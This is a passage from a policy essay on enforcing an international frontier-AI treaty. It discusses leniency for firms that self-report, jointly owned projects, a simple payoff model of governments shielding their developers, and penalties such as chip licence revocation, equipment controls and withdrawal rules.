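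Australia is considering a related protection for companies. Its parliamentary committee on AI recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must report about unauthorised activity, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a note by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish any breaches they found.

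The government has only accepted a review's recommendation to explore such protections, and its November 2026 announcement did not mention them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The review also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", according to Information Age. Together, the two ideas would sensibly treat companies that report more leniently than those that conceal.

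The Australian plan encourages a foreign company to speak to the country it harmed, but changes little for the company's home government. A treaty would need protection at both the company and government levels, because a government can withhold a developer's report if no one else receives it. Requiring the developer to notify the treaty agency at the same time would prevent this. The committee also suggested that companies training models outside Australia could meet its evaluation rules through the international network of AI safety institutes. An American developer might then rely on an American institute, which would be a weak check if Washington were protecting the company.

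### Projects that no single state owns

A treaty could also try to ensure that no government has a champion of its own. If several states jointly owned the most advanced AI projects, each would bear only part of the loss from punishing a breach, and each could see what the others were doing.

The enrichment company Urenco is probably the closest precedent. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to create it in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and German energy companies own the rest. The three governments jointly supervise it and must agree on sensitive matters such as technology transfers. The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, and none of the three has used it to make weapons secretly. But A. Q. Khan took Urenco's designs to Pakistan. Sharing a technology among several countries may reduce shielding, but it may also make theft easier because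 more people and contractors handle the technology.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for an American-led partnership of allied governments and private companies to develop frontier AI. Suppose four great powers held equal shares in such a project. If the project broke the cap, each partner's L would be 25 instead of 100. The expected cost of shielding is 35 when p is 0.5 and S is 50, so each partner would prefer to punish. p would probably rise too, since engineers from four countries would work on the project and any of their governments could expose it.

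The result depends on equal shares. A country with 70 percent of the value would have an L of 70 and would still shield the project. The country that hosts the machines would also have an advantage, because its police control the building. In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but never received any enriched uranium from it.

An alliance could also shield its joint project from accountability to other countries. Beijing would see a partnership led by the United States as a larger national champion backed by more governments. Shared ownership would solve the hardest case only if the United States and China were both owners. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on much less than shared ownership.

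### What could make shielding too expensive for a great power

Leniency alone does not change a great power's decision, since shielding would still cost it only 35 with L cut to 60. The table shows what would. In the last row, exposure also removes the benefit of shielding.

| Great power with p = 0.5 | Expected gain from shielding | Expected cost of shielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leniency, S = 50 | 100 | 35 | Shields |
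| Leniency, S = 50 | 60 | 35 | Shields |
| Leniency, S = 110 | 60 | 65 | Punishes |
| Leniency, S = 50, benefit lost on exposure | 30 | 35 | Punishes |

S would have to exceed (60 − 10) / 0.5 = 100 with leniency, twice its starting value, and 180 without it. The last row is more encouraging because the government punishes the firm even though other states add nothing to S. But a great power would give up that benefit only under pressure, which again depends on the penalties available.

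One possible penalty is mutual suspension, in which the other great power stops observing the cap. This needs no court or army, and treaty law already allows it in response to a serious breach. But full suspension would end the treaty, so the accuser might hesitate to use it. A right to match the violation would be a more credible threat. If a panel found that an American developer had made a run at four times the cap and Washington had covered it up, China could make one run of the same size under inspection. This would cancel much of the American gain without ending the agreement. But it would also produce a second dangerous model, so it is a poor remedy for any breach that was itself dangerous.

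Chip supply chains offer different kinds of leverage over China and the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that inspectors had found compliant. This restriction would hardly hurt the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. It would also give little leverage over China unless the treaty first reopened chip sales there in return for inspections.

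Chip-making machines are a better lever against Washington. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require Executive Council consensus for any transfer of this equipment, even between members, after an assessment of whether the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement. With the United States and China both on the council, Beijing could hold up Dutch machines bound for a factory in Arizona, and Washington could hold up machines bound for one in Shanghai. The penalty would work slowly, because existing chips and factories would keep running for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also doubts that shared export controls would still work if a country later decided to break the agreement.

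A faster penalty would act on the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that let chips operate, or triggering built-in limits that shut them down. If each chip needed a new licence every month, a government that covered up a breach could lose much of its computing power within weeks. The same chips might run hospital software and bank fraud checks, so the penalty would also affect many people who had nothing to do with the breach. It would also require letting a foreign body shut down the country's data centres, and neither great power is likely to agree to that except in return for the ability to shut down the other's.

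Losing market access is the most familiar penalty and the one that led Japan to act in 1987. Europe, Japan, South Korea and other rich markets together buy a great deal from American AI companies, and China's exporters depend on foreign customers too. Each market acting alone is vulnerable to threats, such as the tariffs Trump promised after the EU fined Google. A certification rule that applied to all members automatically would be harder to bargain away, because Washington would have to press every member at once. But most of those members rely on the United States for defence and might look for a way out.

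A combination of measures is more plausible than any single one, but it may be fragile. If lost markets and equipment controls each added 30 to the great power's S of 50, S would be 110 and the government would punish its developer. If either measure collapsed, S would be 80 and the cost of shielding would be 0.5 × 80 + 10 = 50, less than the gain of 60.

### When penalties drive states out

Because a government can leave the treaty to escape a heavy penalty, the penalty deters it only up to the cost of leaving. Suppose the treaty sets S at 110 but a great power would lose only 80 by withdrawing. It will then treat 80 as its largest possible loss, and shielding will cost it 50, as in the last example. Raising the official penalty to 200 would not deter it any further, though it might make the government leave sooner.

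A state that breaches the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology and face Security Council sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing the treaty's clause on "extraordinary events", and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that other states have never universally recognised the withdrawal. They have since imposed heavy sanctions, but North Korea has not given up its weapons.

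One remedy is for a treaty to keep authority over breaches that happened before a state left, as the Rome Statute does. The Philippines left the ICC in March 2019, a year after the prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The court kept its jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and in March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague. By then his successor had fallen out with his family, so domestic politics had a lot to do with the arrest. But the court still had jurisdiction when the government's interests changed. An AI treaty with the same rule would let partners pursue a concealed breach after a change of president.

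Another remedy is to make members worse off if they leave. The If Anyone Builds It draft would allow only members to operate large groups of AI chips, and only under supervision. It would normally bar sales of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. Scher and colleagues would also let the council limit total chip production, so that no member could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving. These rules would be very effective against a country that imports its chips. The United States could probably withstand them, and so could China if its domestic chip industry matured.

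The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy AI hardware in a country that is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, whether or not that country is a member. This threat is dangerous and hard to believe when made against a nuclear-armed state. It could also discourage governments from joining, since they would be agreeing in advance that others might attack them over a disputed training run.

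Harsh terms can keep great powers from joining. McBride and Thierer call it "foolish" for the United States to accept formally binding limits on AI, and heavy automatic penalties would give that view more support in Congress. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could begin and admit others later. That might produce an agreement sooner, but a group without the United States or China would have little control over most frontier developers. A treaty that both would sign will probably have to start with leniency, protection of secrets and modest fixed penalties, then add stronger penalties once each country has seen the other punish one of its own firms.
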